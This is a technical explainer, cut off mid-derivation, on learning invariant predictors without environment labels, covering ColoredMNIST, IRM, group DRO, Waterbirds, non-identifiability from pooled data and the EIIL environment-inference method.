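# Learning invariant predictors without labelled environments

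## What is lost when training data carry no environment labels?

Invariant learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with predictors that keep working when the source of the data changes. In ordinary supervised learning, a training algorithm receives examples, each an input $x$ (such as an image) with a label $y$, and adjusts a model to minimize its average loss, a numerical measure of error, on those examples. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Its guarantees assume that later examples will come from the same distribution as the training data, but often they do not. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2024) recount in *Discovering Environments with XRM* that during the COVID-19 pandemic, classifiers for chest X-rays relied on incidental cues such as the patient's age or position, and failed in new hospitals.

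Invariant learning starts from data gathered in several environments. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as one hospital, year or camera, under which the joint distribution of inputs and labels stays fixed. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment. Spurious features predict the label during training, but the strength or even the direction of that relation changes between environments. If each training example is labelled with its environment, an algorithm can in principle tell the two kinds of feature apart by comparing environments. Many datasets lack these environment labels, so methods for learning invariant predictors without them try to get the same result from data in which examples from several environments are mixed together.

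### Colour and shape in ColoredMNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built ColoredMNIST, an artificial problem in which the experimenter sets every correlation. They took greyscale images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset and gave each a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They then flipped a random 25% of these labels, so the digit's shape predicts the final label with at most 75% accuracy. Finally, they coloured each image red or green, with the colour depending on the final label rather than on the digit. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of images in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test environment.

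| Accuracy of the rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Both pooled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Predict from colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Shape is the invariant feature here, and colour is the spurious one. The order of construction also has a causal reading, in which shape helps determine the label and the label helps determine the colour. Several papers, including *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), equate the invariant features with the direct causes of the label, because the label's dependence on its causes stays the same under any intervention that does not act on the label itself.

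ERM on the pooled images leads to the colour rule. Colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, and their errors are independent given the label. Colour is therefore right and shape wrong in 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of images, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. When the two disagree, colour is right roughly two times in three, so the most accurate rule on the pool ignores shape. More images from the same two environments would not change this, and neither would training on one environment alone, since colour is more accurate than shape in each.

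A rule that predicts the label from colour alone is right one time in ten at test. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments but only 17.1% at test, where random guessing would give 50%. A network that saw only greyscale versions of the images, and so could not use colour, scored 73.0% at test.

### The invariance condition and IRM

The evidence against colour is the gap between 80% and 90%. To use it, an algorithm needs a test for whether a feature's relation to the label has changed. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write the condition as

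$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\ e_1] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\ e_2]$$

for every pair of environments $e_1, e_2$ and every value $h$. Here $\Phi$ is the representation, the function that turns an input into the features on which a classifier then works.

If $\Phi$ extracts colour, the condition fails, because about 80% of red images have label 1 in the first environment and about 90% in the second. If $\Phi$ extracts shape, the condition holds, because about 75% of the digits 5 to 9 have label 1 in both environments. A representation that keeps both features also fails, because 92% of red images of the digits 5 to 9 have label 1 in the first environment and 96% in the second. The condition also holds for a representation that maps every image to the same value, which is useless for prediction, so a training objective has to reward accuracy too.

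Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, combines the two demands. It seeks a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every environment at once, and among such representations it seeks the one with the lowest loss. That is a hard nested optimization, so in practice they minimize

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

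where $\Phi$ is now the entire predictor and $R^e$ is its average loss on the examples from environment $e$. The second term is an invariance penalty. The number $w$ is a dummy classifier, fixed at 1, that multiplies the model's output, and the gradient measures how much environment $e$ would gain from a different multiplier. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts against accuracy. The environment label enters through $R^e$, since an algorithm cannot compute an average over environment $e$ without knowing which examples belong to it.

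ColoredMNIST shows what is lost without environment labels. The best colour-only model on the pooled data gives 85% probability to whichever class the colour indicates. This is overconfident in the first environment, where a smaller $w$ would lower the loss, and underconfident in the second, where a larger $w$ would. The two gradients are equal and opposite, so their squares add up to a positive penalty. Without environment labels, the penalty can use only the average gradient over the pool. The two gradients cancel, and the penalty on the colour model is exactly zero, as it is for the best shape-only model. The models can then be compared only by their loss, which is lower for the colour model. Other methods face the same problem, since Lin and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, input-label pairs alone cannot determine which features are invariant.

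Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, states the requirement as a conditional independence, $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$: given the features, the environment $E$ gives no further information about the label $Y$. This condition excludes a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label differs between environments. If colour had agreed with the label in 85% of images in both training environments, it would have satisfied the condition. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes this danger for spurious features in general. An experimenter cannot create useful environments by splitting pooled data at will. Two random halves follow the same distribution, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, and a split on an arbitrary variable may destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find. In the extreme case, splitting the images by their final label would make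 shape look as unstable as colour.

Even good environment labels do not guarantee success. IRM reached 66.9% test accuracy on ColoredMNIST, far above ERM and fairly close to the greyscale network. But Creager and colleagues cite a careful comparison on image benchmarks in which neither IRM nor other invariant learners consistently beat ERM, and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, now writes that the evidence for its superiority "was limited". ColoredMNIST is best read as a demonstration of the mechanism, and it is weak evidence of how large a gain to expect on natural data.

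### Group DRO and Waterbirds

A second family of methods uses a finer kind of label. A group is the set of examples that share a class label and a value of the spurious attribute, such as all green images with label 1. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) adapted to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

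$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{P}_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $\ell$ is the loss on one example, and $\hat{P}_g$ is the training examples in group $g$. The maximum is taken over groups, so every training example must be a triplet $(x, y, g)$, although the model never receives $g$ as an input and does not need it at test time.

On ColoredMNIST, the colour rule is right on every image in two of the four groups and wrong on every image in the other two, while the shape rule is right on about 75% of each group. Colour therefore has the better average accuracy, but shape has the better worst-group accuracy, about 75% to 0%. Environment labels could not replace group labels here, because colour still scores 80% in the worse of the two training environments, so minimizing the loss of the worst environment would keep the colour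 rule. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 73.1% worst-group accuracy when colour agreed with the label in 80% of training images, compared with 30.9% for ERM. At 99% agreement, which left very few counterexamples to learn from, these accuracies fell to 38.7% and 8.5%.

Sagawa and colleagues also constructed Waterbirds, now a common benchmark in this literature. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto landscapes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land, so the background is a spurious feature. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. *ExMap* (2024) lists the sizes of the other groups.

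| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

Some later papers attach these numbers to the wrong groups. Pezeshki and colleagues call landbirds on water the smallest group, and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) assigns the 3,498 images to waterbirds on water.

The usual measure on such data is worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. A standard image network trained by ERM on Waterbirds reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The average barely reflects this failure because it weights groups by their share of the training data. Misclassifying 40% of a group as small as the 56 waterbirds on land would lower it by less than half a percentage point.

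Group labels solve much of this problem, though not automatically. A large network can fit every training image, and when every group's loss is near zero, group DRO has almost no worst-group loss left to reduce. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender the spurious attribute, group DRO with default settings and ERM both had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues regularized the network strongly enough that it could no longer fit the training set perfectly, group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7%. On Waterbirds, after a wider search over settings, it reached 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ERM.

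### Why the labels are missing

The most obvious reason for missing environment labels is the cost of labelling. Someone has to look at each image and note the background, then repeat the process for any other suspected cue. In other cases the information exists but cannot be obtained. Creager and colleagues mention privacy limits, and sensitive personal attributes whose values may be impossible to collect. They also describe the opposite problem, where a medical image comes with a device number, a hospital and a department, and it is unclear which of these should define the environments. Lopez-Paz, drawing on the philosophy of social science, reports that there is no "golden recipe" for that choice.

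Dataset makers often had a record of the environments and discarded it. The digits in MNIST came from different writers under different conditions, and the dataset's makers shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. Such shuffling is routine because standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples share a distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues object that it destroys information about what is stable across writers.

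The hardest case is a cue that nobody has noticed. Annotators can label backgrounds only after someone suspects that backgrounds matter, and Pezeshki and colleagues add that people may be unable to see the patterns that mislead a network. Spending more on annotation does not help in this case, which is where a method that works without labels would be most useful.

### Three levels of supervision

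"Without labels" has meant different things in different papers. Machine-learning projects normally hold out some examples as a validation set, which the experimenter uses to compare settings and decide when to stop training. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark study of more than 10,000 trained models, distinguishes three levels of supervision, according to whether the training and validation sets have group labels. At the first level, both sets have them, and group DRO can run as designed. At the second, only the validation set has them. The training algorithm cannot use group labels, but the experimenter can still use them to pick the model with the best worst-group accuracy. *Just Train Twice* (2021), an influential reweighting method, belongs to this level, as does *ProME* (2026). At the third level, neither set has group labels.

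A method that depends on groups becomes much less accurate from the first level to the third. Pezeshki and colleagues found that group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.5% to 67.3% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 68.4% on CelebA when it had only class labels to define its groups.

The value of the validation labels is less settled. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of choosing the stopping point without them. Compared with an ideal choice, choosing by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points across six datasets. Choosing by worst-class accuracy, which requires no group labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points on average, though by 5.0 on CelebA. Pezeshki and colleagues object on principle to using environment labels for validation, because if the aim is to discover environments, a validation set in which people have already marked them defeats the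 purpose.

Results at the third level also need careful interpretation, especially on Waterbirds. Its validation set spreads each kind of bird evenly over land and water, so plain validation accuracy gives the rare combinations far more weight than the training set does. Sagawa and colleagues chose this balance to get stable comparisons, and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set. The test set also always has group labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses them only to compute worst-group accuracy in its run without group annotations. Worst-group accuracy can't be computed without these labels, so every such benchmark concerns a spurious feature that somebody had already found.

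## Can invariant features be identified from pooled data alone?

In general, no algorithm can identify invariant features from pooled data alone. Two processes can generate identical pooled data but differ in which feature is invariant, and a learner given only that data cannot tell which process generated it. Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with a small example using the numbers from ColoredMNIST.

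### Two processes behind one pool

Reduce each image to two binary features, shape and colour, each of which points to label 0 or label 1. Half of the examples in the pool have each label, and shape and colour agree with it independently, at ColoredMNIST's pooled rates of 75% and 85%. Multiplying these rates gives four joint probabilities:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{both agree with the label}) &= 0.75\times 0.85 = 0.6375\\
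P(\text{only shape agrees}) &= 0.75\times 0.15 = 0.1125\\
P(\text{only colour agrees}) &= 0.25\times 0.85 = 0.2125\\
P(\text{neither agrees}) &= 0.25\times 0.15 = 0.0375
\end{aligned}
$$

The pool contains nothing else about the two features. More examples would only make the estimates of these four numbers more precise.

ColoredMNIST's own process is one that produces them. In this process, which can be called shape-first, the label depends on the shape and the colour depends on the label. Colour and label agree 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

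In the rival, colour-first process, a fair coin picks the colour, the label matches the colour with probability 0.85, and the shape then matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. Here colour is invariant and shape is spurious. If each environment supplies half of the pool, the two processes give the following probabilities.

| Process and environment | Both agree | Only shape | Only colour | Neither |
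|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-first, environment 1 | 0.6000 | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| Shape-first, environment 2 | 0.6750 | 0.0750 | 0.2250 | 0.0250 |
| Shape-first, pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |
| Colour-first, environment 1 | 0.6800 | 0.1200 | 0.1700 | 0.0300 |
| Colour-first, environment 2 | 0.5950 | 0.1050 | 0.2550 | 0.0450 |
| Colour-first, pooled | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

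The pooled rows match because each entry is the product of a fixed rate and a changing one. Pooling averages the changing rate, so 0.8 and 0.9 become 0.85, and 0.8 and 0.7 become 0.75.

A learning algorithm trained only on the pooled data must therefore return the same predictor in both cases. On a test set where the spurious feature rarely agrees with the label, a colour rule fails if the data came from the shape-first process, and a shape rule fails if they came from the colour-first process. Using both features does not solve this, because the predictor must still follow one of them when they disagree.

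Environment labels reveal which feature is invariant. Under the shape-first process, only colour's agreement with the target label changes between environments. Under the colour-first process, colour's agreement stays at 85% while shape's drops from 80% to 70%. IRM would pick the right feature in either case if given the environment labels.

Sorting the pooled images cannot reconstruct the environments, because the same pool can be split into either the shape-first or the colour-first pair, and nothing in the data favours one split over the other. Assigning to environment 1 a random 47% of the images whose colour agrees with the label and 67% of those whose colour disagrees produces the shape-first pair. Assigning to it a random 53% of the images whose shape agrees with the label and 40% of those whose shape disagrees produces the colour-first pair.

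### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to essentially any pooled distribution. Let $X_v$ be the invariant features and $X_s$ the spurious ones. Then there is another pair of invariant and spurious features, $X'_v$ and $X'_s$, such that $X'_v$ includes some of the features in $X_s$ and the pair, together with some noise variables, generates exactly the same distribution $P(X,Y)$.

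The proof swaps the roles of the features. With one feature of each kind, any joint distribution can be written as

$$P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y, X_s).$$

The right-hand side, read from left to right, describes how to sample the old spurious feature first, then the label from it, and finally the old invariant feature. To turn this into a causal process, the proof uses the inverse of the conditional cumulative distribution function to write the label as a function of $X_s$ and independent noise. It draws $\eta_1$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets the label to the smallest $y$ for which $P(Y\le y\mid X_s)\ge \eta_1$. For instance, when the colour indicates label 1, label 0 has probability 0.15, so the label is 0 if $\eta_1\le 0.15$ and 1 otherwise. A second uniform number $\eta_2$ generates the old invariant feature in the same way. If there are several invariant features,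 the proof moves one of them to the spurious side and all the spurious features to the invariant side.

This reproduces the pooled data, though the proof does not specify the environments. They are easy to add by letting the distribution of $\eta_2$ differ between environments while averaging to uniform. The label's relation to $X_s$ then stays the same across them, and the old invariant feature can become the unstable one, as shape does in the colour-first process.

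The theorem implies that no method using only input-label pairs is guaranteed to find the invariant features for every data-generating process, even with unlimited data and computing power. A user also cannot confirm that a method will work on a particular pool by inspecting it, because a different process with different invariant features could have produced the same data.

It does not rule out success on a particular problem. A method may favour one of the two explanations, and it works if that explanation is true. Lin and colleagues think this is why existing methods do well in the settings their authors consider. Methods that start from a reference model need that model to rely heavily or fully on the spurious feature. Some clustering methods need spurious features to differ more between clusters than causal ones do. Both requirements are assumptions that the pooled data cannot confirm.

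The theorem also does not establish how plausible the rival process is. A person who knows how bird photographs are taken would not believe that the background determines the species, but that knowledge comes from outside the pooled data. Recorded side information, such as the time or place of collection, can also restore identifiability under certain conditions.

### ColoredMNIST and its mirror image

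Lin and colleagues turned the colour-first process into a dataset, MCOLOR, made from the same digits and colours as ColoredMNIST. Its training pool has the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label as ColoredMNIST's, but colour is the invariant feature. At test, shape agrees with the label only 10% of the time. They compared ERM and IRM with two methods that use no environment labels: EIIL, the environment-inference method of Creager and colleagues, and Learning from Failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a first, shallow network gets wrong.

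| Method | Environment labels | ColoredMNIST test accuracy | MCOLOR test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the invariant feature only (oracle) | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |

EIIL matches IRM on ColoredMNIST without using environment labels, but on MCOLOR its accuracy falls to 17.8%, far below plain ERM's 80.1%. Its training accuracy on MCOLOR was 74.0%, about what shape alone would give, so EIIL had apparently learned shape on both datasets. This happens because EIIL looks for environments in which its reference model's features appear as unstable as possible. An ERM reference model learns colour from either pool, so EIIL discards colour whether or not it is spurious. EIIL's success on ColoredMNIST is therefore accidental, as is ERM's on MCOLOR, where colour happens to be the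 invariant feature.

The scores fit the theorem closely. A shape rule would score 75% on the ColoredMNIST test set and 10% on MCOLOR's, a total of 85 points. A colour rule would score 10% and 85%, a total of 95. The two training pools have the same distribution, so a method without environment labels should learn the same rule from both, apart from chance variation, and its total should be in or near the range of 85 to 95. EIIL's total is 85.0, ERM's is 94.6 and LfF's is 95.4. IRM's is 151.1, which is too high for any method that learns one such rule for both datasets.

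The experiment shows that a good score on ColoredMNIST is poor evidence that a method detects invariance, because a method that always relied on the less accurate of two features would score just as well. But the experiment is artificial, and it doesn't show how often real data resemble MCOLOR.

### The same problem in graph data

The same question arises for graph data, such as molecules described by their atoms and bonds, where the aim is to find the invariant subgraph, the part of the graph whose relation to the label is stable. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, study artificial graphs, each built from two pieces. The invariant piece disagrees with the label with probability $\alpha$ in every environment, and the spurious piece does so with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment $e$.

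If two equally large environments both have $\alpha = 0.2$, but $\beta_e$ is $0.1$ in one and $0.3$ in the other, then each piece disagrees with the label 20% of the time in the pool, and swapping their roles leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. The general proof repeats the argument about shape and colour. A pool with average error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ could come from environments where the first rate is fixed and the second varies, or the reverse. Given only the pool, any algorithm that identifies the invariant piece in one case misidentifies it in the other.

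Some graph methods try to solve this problem by generating new environments. They estimate which piece of each graph is invariant, recombine pieces from different graphs, and give each new graph the label that belonged to its supposedly invariant piece. Chen and colleagues show what happens when a method picks the spurious piece by mistake. Suppose the invariant piece gives the wrong label 25% of the time, and the spurious piece 10% and 20% of the time in the two environments. After recombination, the spurious piece is wrong 15% of the time and the invariant piece 50%, so the invariant piece is useless for prediction and the new data strongly support the mistaken estimate.

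Chen and colleagues then propose two assumptions that they regard as the minimum for learning to be feasible. Variation sufficiency requires that for every spurious subgraph, at least two training environments differ in its relation to the label, while the invariant subgraph's relation stays the same. Without this even environment labels would not help. Variation consistency is written as

$$H(C\mid Y)\neq H(S\mid Y)\quad\text{in every training environment.}$$

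Here $C$ and $S$ are the hidden factors behind the invariant and spurious subgraphs, and $H$ is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about each factor once the label is known. Lower entropy means a stronger correlation with the label. The condition is intended to ensure that the same subgraph is more strongly correlated with the label in all environments.

As stated, this second assumption does not resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, although Chen and colleagues write that it does. In the shape-first process, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. In the colour-first process, colour agrees 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Colour is the stronger feature in every environment of both processes, so both satisfy variation consistency,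 yet they still produce the same pooled data.

Chen and colleagues' own method, GALA, trains an assistant model by ERM and separates the graphs that the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. It then looks for the subgraph that graphs of the same class share most consistently across the two sets. The proof that this works also assumes that, once the label is known, the spurious subgraphs in one set carry no information about those in the other. They say this follows from variation sufficiency. But variation sufficiency concerns the true environments, whereas the two sets come from the assistant's mistakes, and nothing guarantees that the sets match the environments. On the shape and colour data, GALA would select shape under either process if the assistant had learned colour.

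The experimental results are nevertheless good. On three-class versions of the artificial graphs, GALA scored 84.3% when the invariant piece was stronger (0.8 against 0.6) and 72.5% when the spurious piece was stronger (0.9 against 0.7). ERM scored 77.3% and 42.7%. Two methods that infer environment labels, MoleOOD and GIL, scored 34.8% and 40.1% when the spurious piece was stronger. GALA therefore succeeded whichever piece was stronger, which EIIL did not, but no two of the four datasets in this test were exact mirror images, so the test did not include the problem that defeats every method. GALA also scored 68.9% on a graph version of ColoredMNIST, where ERM scored 21.6%. On a graph version of MCOLOR with the same training pool, GALA would learn the same predictor and fail.

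### Limits that remain with environment labels

Even a method that recovered the true environments would face the limits of ordinary invariant learning, which several papers from 2025 and 2026 have made more precise.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) proves that the direct causes of the label are the smallest invariant set of features, but usually not the only one. The common description of the invariant features as the direct causes is therefore only partly right. The result assumes that no environment alters the mechanism that produces the label and that the environments vary enough in other respects. Under these assumptions, a set of features is invariant exactly when it contains all the direct causes and none of the label's direct or indirect effects. Adding an irrelevant variable to the direct causes leaves the set invariant, as does adding a remote cause that acts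 on the label only through them.

"Vary enough" covers two conditions. If a set of features includes an effect of the label, its relation to the label must change between some pair of environments. The same must be true if the set omits a direct cause of the label. Patel's simulations show that either condition can fail while the other holds. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) uses similar conditions and also requires that spurious predictors not exactly compensate for an omitted invariant predictor.

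Even when the conditions hold, testing for invariance is easy to get wrong. Patel ran tests on the true direct causes, where a correct test should wrongly reject invariance 5% of the time. One natural design did so 49.3% of the time and another did so every time. Large differences between environments make instability detectable, but they also place the environments in different regions of the feature space, and that separation can lead a test to reject invariance even when the label's relationship to the features hasn't changed.

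The number of environments matters too. In a small simulation in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), two environments left two candidates, one feature alone and the same feature paired with another, and a third environment eliminated the pair. In general, the number needed depends on what the environments change. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear model with $d$ feature dimensions, $k$ of them invariant, in which the spurious part equals the label times an environment-specific vector $\mu^{(e)}$, plus noise. Comparing environments exposes a spurious direction only if their vectors differ along it. Because $m$ environments provide at most $m-1$ independent differences, exposing all $d-k$ spurious directions takes at least $d-k+1$ environments. That means two environments for one spurious direction,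 as in ColoredMNIST, and 17 for 20 dimensions of which 4 are invariant. Exposing every spurious direction is sufficient, but fewer environments can be enough if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, need only three environments, a base and two auxiliary ones, however many variables there are. From these they recover the whole causal graph, the diagram of which variable causes which. Take a cause $x_1$ and an effect $x_2$ that depends on $x_1$ and a noise term $s_2$. For each auxiliary environment $e$, they compare the slope of the log density in the direction of $x_2$ with its slope in the base environment:

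$$\Delta_e=\frac{\partial s_2}{\partial x_2}\cdot\frac{d}{ds_2}\Big(\log p^0(s_2)-\log p^e(s_2)\Big).$$

The first factor depends on the mechanism, which is the same in every environment, so it cancels in the ratio $\Delta_1/\Delta_2$. The remainder depends only on $s_2$, so it is independent of the cause. If the variables' roles are swapped, the corresponding ratio is generally not independent of the other variable, and this difference identifies the causal direction. Two auxiliary environments are needed to provide the two differences in the ratio.

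The low count depends on strong assumptions. The mechanisms must be smooth and invertible, which excludes binary class labels, and the distribution of every noise term must shift. If the label's noise shifts, the label's conditional relation to its causes will usually change too, in which case those causes fail the invariance condition that IRM relies on. Montagna and Locatello hold the mechanism fixed, which is a different kind of invariance, so their count does not carry over to IRM. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) gives a count that, under its own model, grows only as $\log d$ for $d$ hidden causal variables, even if nobody knows which variables each environment altered.

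Diversity can matter more than the count. In Zhou and colleagues' model, if $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in all environments, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Otherwise recovery becomes possible around a critical sample size per environment,

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2},$$

where $\gamma$ measures how far the spurious features' behaviour differs between environments. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data required. The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, since a large difference in one direction reveals nothing about the others. In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20% to 100%.

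Zhou and colleagues' evidence from image benchmarks is harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74% in the low-diversity setting to 86% in the high-diversity setting for IRM, and from 68% to 84% for ERM, which ignores environments. They had also reduced the spurious correlation in the high-diversity setting, which would help any method, so these results do not isolate the value of diverse environments.

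The last obstacle is computation. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, consider a linear predictor and two labelled environments. For a given subset of features, it is easy to fit a regression in each environment and check whether the coefficients match, but 30 features have about a billion subsets. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any subset has matching, non-zero coefficients is NP-hard, even when the exact covariances are available and the invariant solution is identifiable. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every such problem in time polynomial in the number of features.

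NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the hard instances might never arise from sampled data. Zhou and colleagues address this by constructing hard problems that can be sampled efficiently. They begin with a sparse-recovery problem, in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few features, and add one spurious feature whose relation to the label varies between environments. Exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a polynomial number of samples but takes exponential time. A fast algorithm for finding this direction would also solve the sparse-recovery problem. Two environments are enough for the construction.

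This barrier depends on the assumption that the sparse-recovery problem is hard, which Zhou and colleagues motivate by related results but do not derive from them. All of the difficulty comes from finding the hidden predictive combination, since a simple comparison of covariances exposes the added spurious feature. The construction therefore shows that invariant learning can be hard because an ordinary prediction problem within it is hard, but it is weaker evidence that removing spurious features is hard in itself. Zhou and colleagues expect ColoredMNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds to be among the easier cases, because these datasets have few spurious cues, which shift strongly enough for simple statistics to detect once the environments are labelled.

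## How can environments be inferred by maximizing an invariance penalty?

The same pooled data can come from processes with different invariant features, so a method without environment labels needs an extra assumption. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), introduced by Creager and colleagues in 2021, assumes that an ordinary model trained on the pool will rely on the spurious feature. It searches for the division of the data under which that model's features appear least stable, then trains a second model that has to be stable across that division.

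EIIL first holds a model fixed and changes the environments to maximize IRM's invariance penalty. It then passes these environments to IRM, which holds them fixed and changes the model to make the same penalty small. Another invariant learner can be used in place of IRM.

### The procedure

The first step is to train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually by ERM, and freeze its parameters. In the second step, each training example $i$ receives a number $q_i(e)$ between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to environment $e$. Creager and colleagues use two environments, so $q_i(2)=1-q_i(1)$, and start from random values. They use probabilities because gradient methods can adjust a probability a little at a time, which is impossible with an all-or-nothing assignment. The loss in environment $e$ then becomes a weighted sum over all $N$ examples:

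$$\tilde R^e(\Phi,q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i).$$

The algorithm searches for the assignments that maximize the gradient penalty on the frozen model:

$$q^*=\arg\max_{q}\ \sum_{e\in\{1,2\}}\Big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1.0}\,\tilde R^e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi,\,q)\Big\|.$$

As in IRM, $w$ is a dummy multiplier on the model's output. The objective omits the average loss, which IRM also minimizes, because the only aim at this stage is to expose instability.

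The third step randomly assigns each example to an environment, placing example $i$ in environment 1 with probability $q_i(1)$. The fourth step trains a new model from scratch on the two environments, using IRM, group DRO or any other method that needs environment labels. Group DRO uses the inferred environments as its groups.

The search adds little time when the network is large. On Waterbirds, total time rose only from 4.716 hours for group DRO to 4.737 for EIIL. The proportional increase was larger on ColoredMNIST, where 10,000 search steps helped raise the total for ten runs from 2.2 minutes for IRM to 6.6 for EIIL.

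### What the search finds

In a two-class task with the usual logarithmic loss, the best assignment has a simple form. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss on example $i$ with respect to $w$. A larger $w$ makes the model more confident. That lowers the loss on examples it classifies correctly, so $g_i$ is negative for them, and raises the loss on its mistakes, so $g_i$ is positive there. The objective is

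$$\frac1N\Big(\Big|\sum_i q_i(1)\,g_i\Big|+\Big|\sum_i q_i(2)\,g_i\Big|\Big).$$

Positive and negative derivatives in the same environment cancel, so the sum is largest when all the examples the reference model gets right are in one environment and all those it gets wrong are in the other.

This explains why EIIL needs a reference model that makes mistakes. If a network has fitted every training example, all the derivatives have the same sign, so they don't cancel under any assignment and the objective has the same value for every $q$. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for only one epoch (one pass through the data) and found that EIIL worked less well with longer training. They suspect that networks learn easy features such as the background first, so an early model makes more of the mistakes that reveal the background's influence.

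### Proposition 1 on ColoredMNIST

Creager and colleagues measure how far a pair of environments violates the invariance condition by the sufficiency gap,

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_2]\,\Big|,$$

where $S(x)$ is the reference model's output. With labels 0 and 1, the gap lies between 0 and 1. Their Proposition 1 concerns a binary label $y$ and a binary spurious feature $z$. If the reference model uses only $z$, then one choice of environments that maximizes the gap puts the examples with $y=z$ in one environment and those with $y\neq z$ in the other. Conversely, if the environments are divided in this way, a model that uses only $z$ has the largest possible gap.

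Suppose the reference model for ColoredMNIST uses only colour. The split puts images whose colour agrees with the label (85%) in environment 1 and the rest in environment 2. All red images then have label 1 in environment 1 and label 0 in environment 2, and the reverse is true for green images, so the gap is 1. In the dataset's original environments the gap is only 0.1, because the label frequencies for each colour differ by ten percentage points between environments.

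Colour now predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other. Shape is correct 75% of the time in both because, given the label, its errors are independent of colour's. This split gives an invariant learner much stronger evidence against colour than the original environments do. For the ideal colour model, which predicts with 85% confidence, the search objective rises from about 0.09 in the original environments to about 0.44 in this split.

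The proposition depends entirely on its premise about the reference model. If that model used only shape, then by the same argument the images whose shape agrees with the label would be put in one environment, and shape would look unstable. This is why EIIL discarded the invariant feature on MCOLOR. When the reference model uses a mixture of features, the search may still find a helpful split, but the proposition no longer guarantees one.

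### Binning and the split by label

For large datasets, Creager and colleagues derive a shortcut that avoids the gradient search. It sorts examples into bins with similar reference-model outputs. Let $s_{ib}$ be 1 if example $i$ is in bin $b$ and 0 otherwise, and write the two labels as $+1$ and $-1$. The violation of the invariance condition is then approximately

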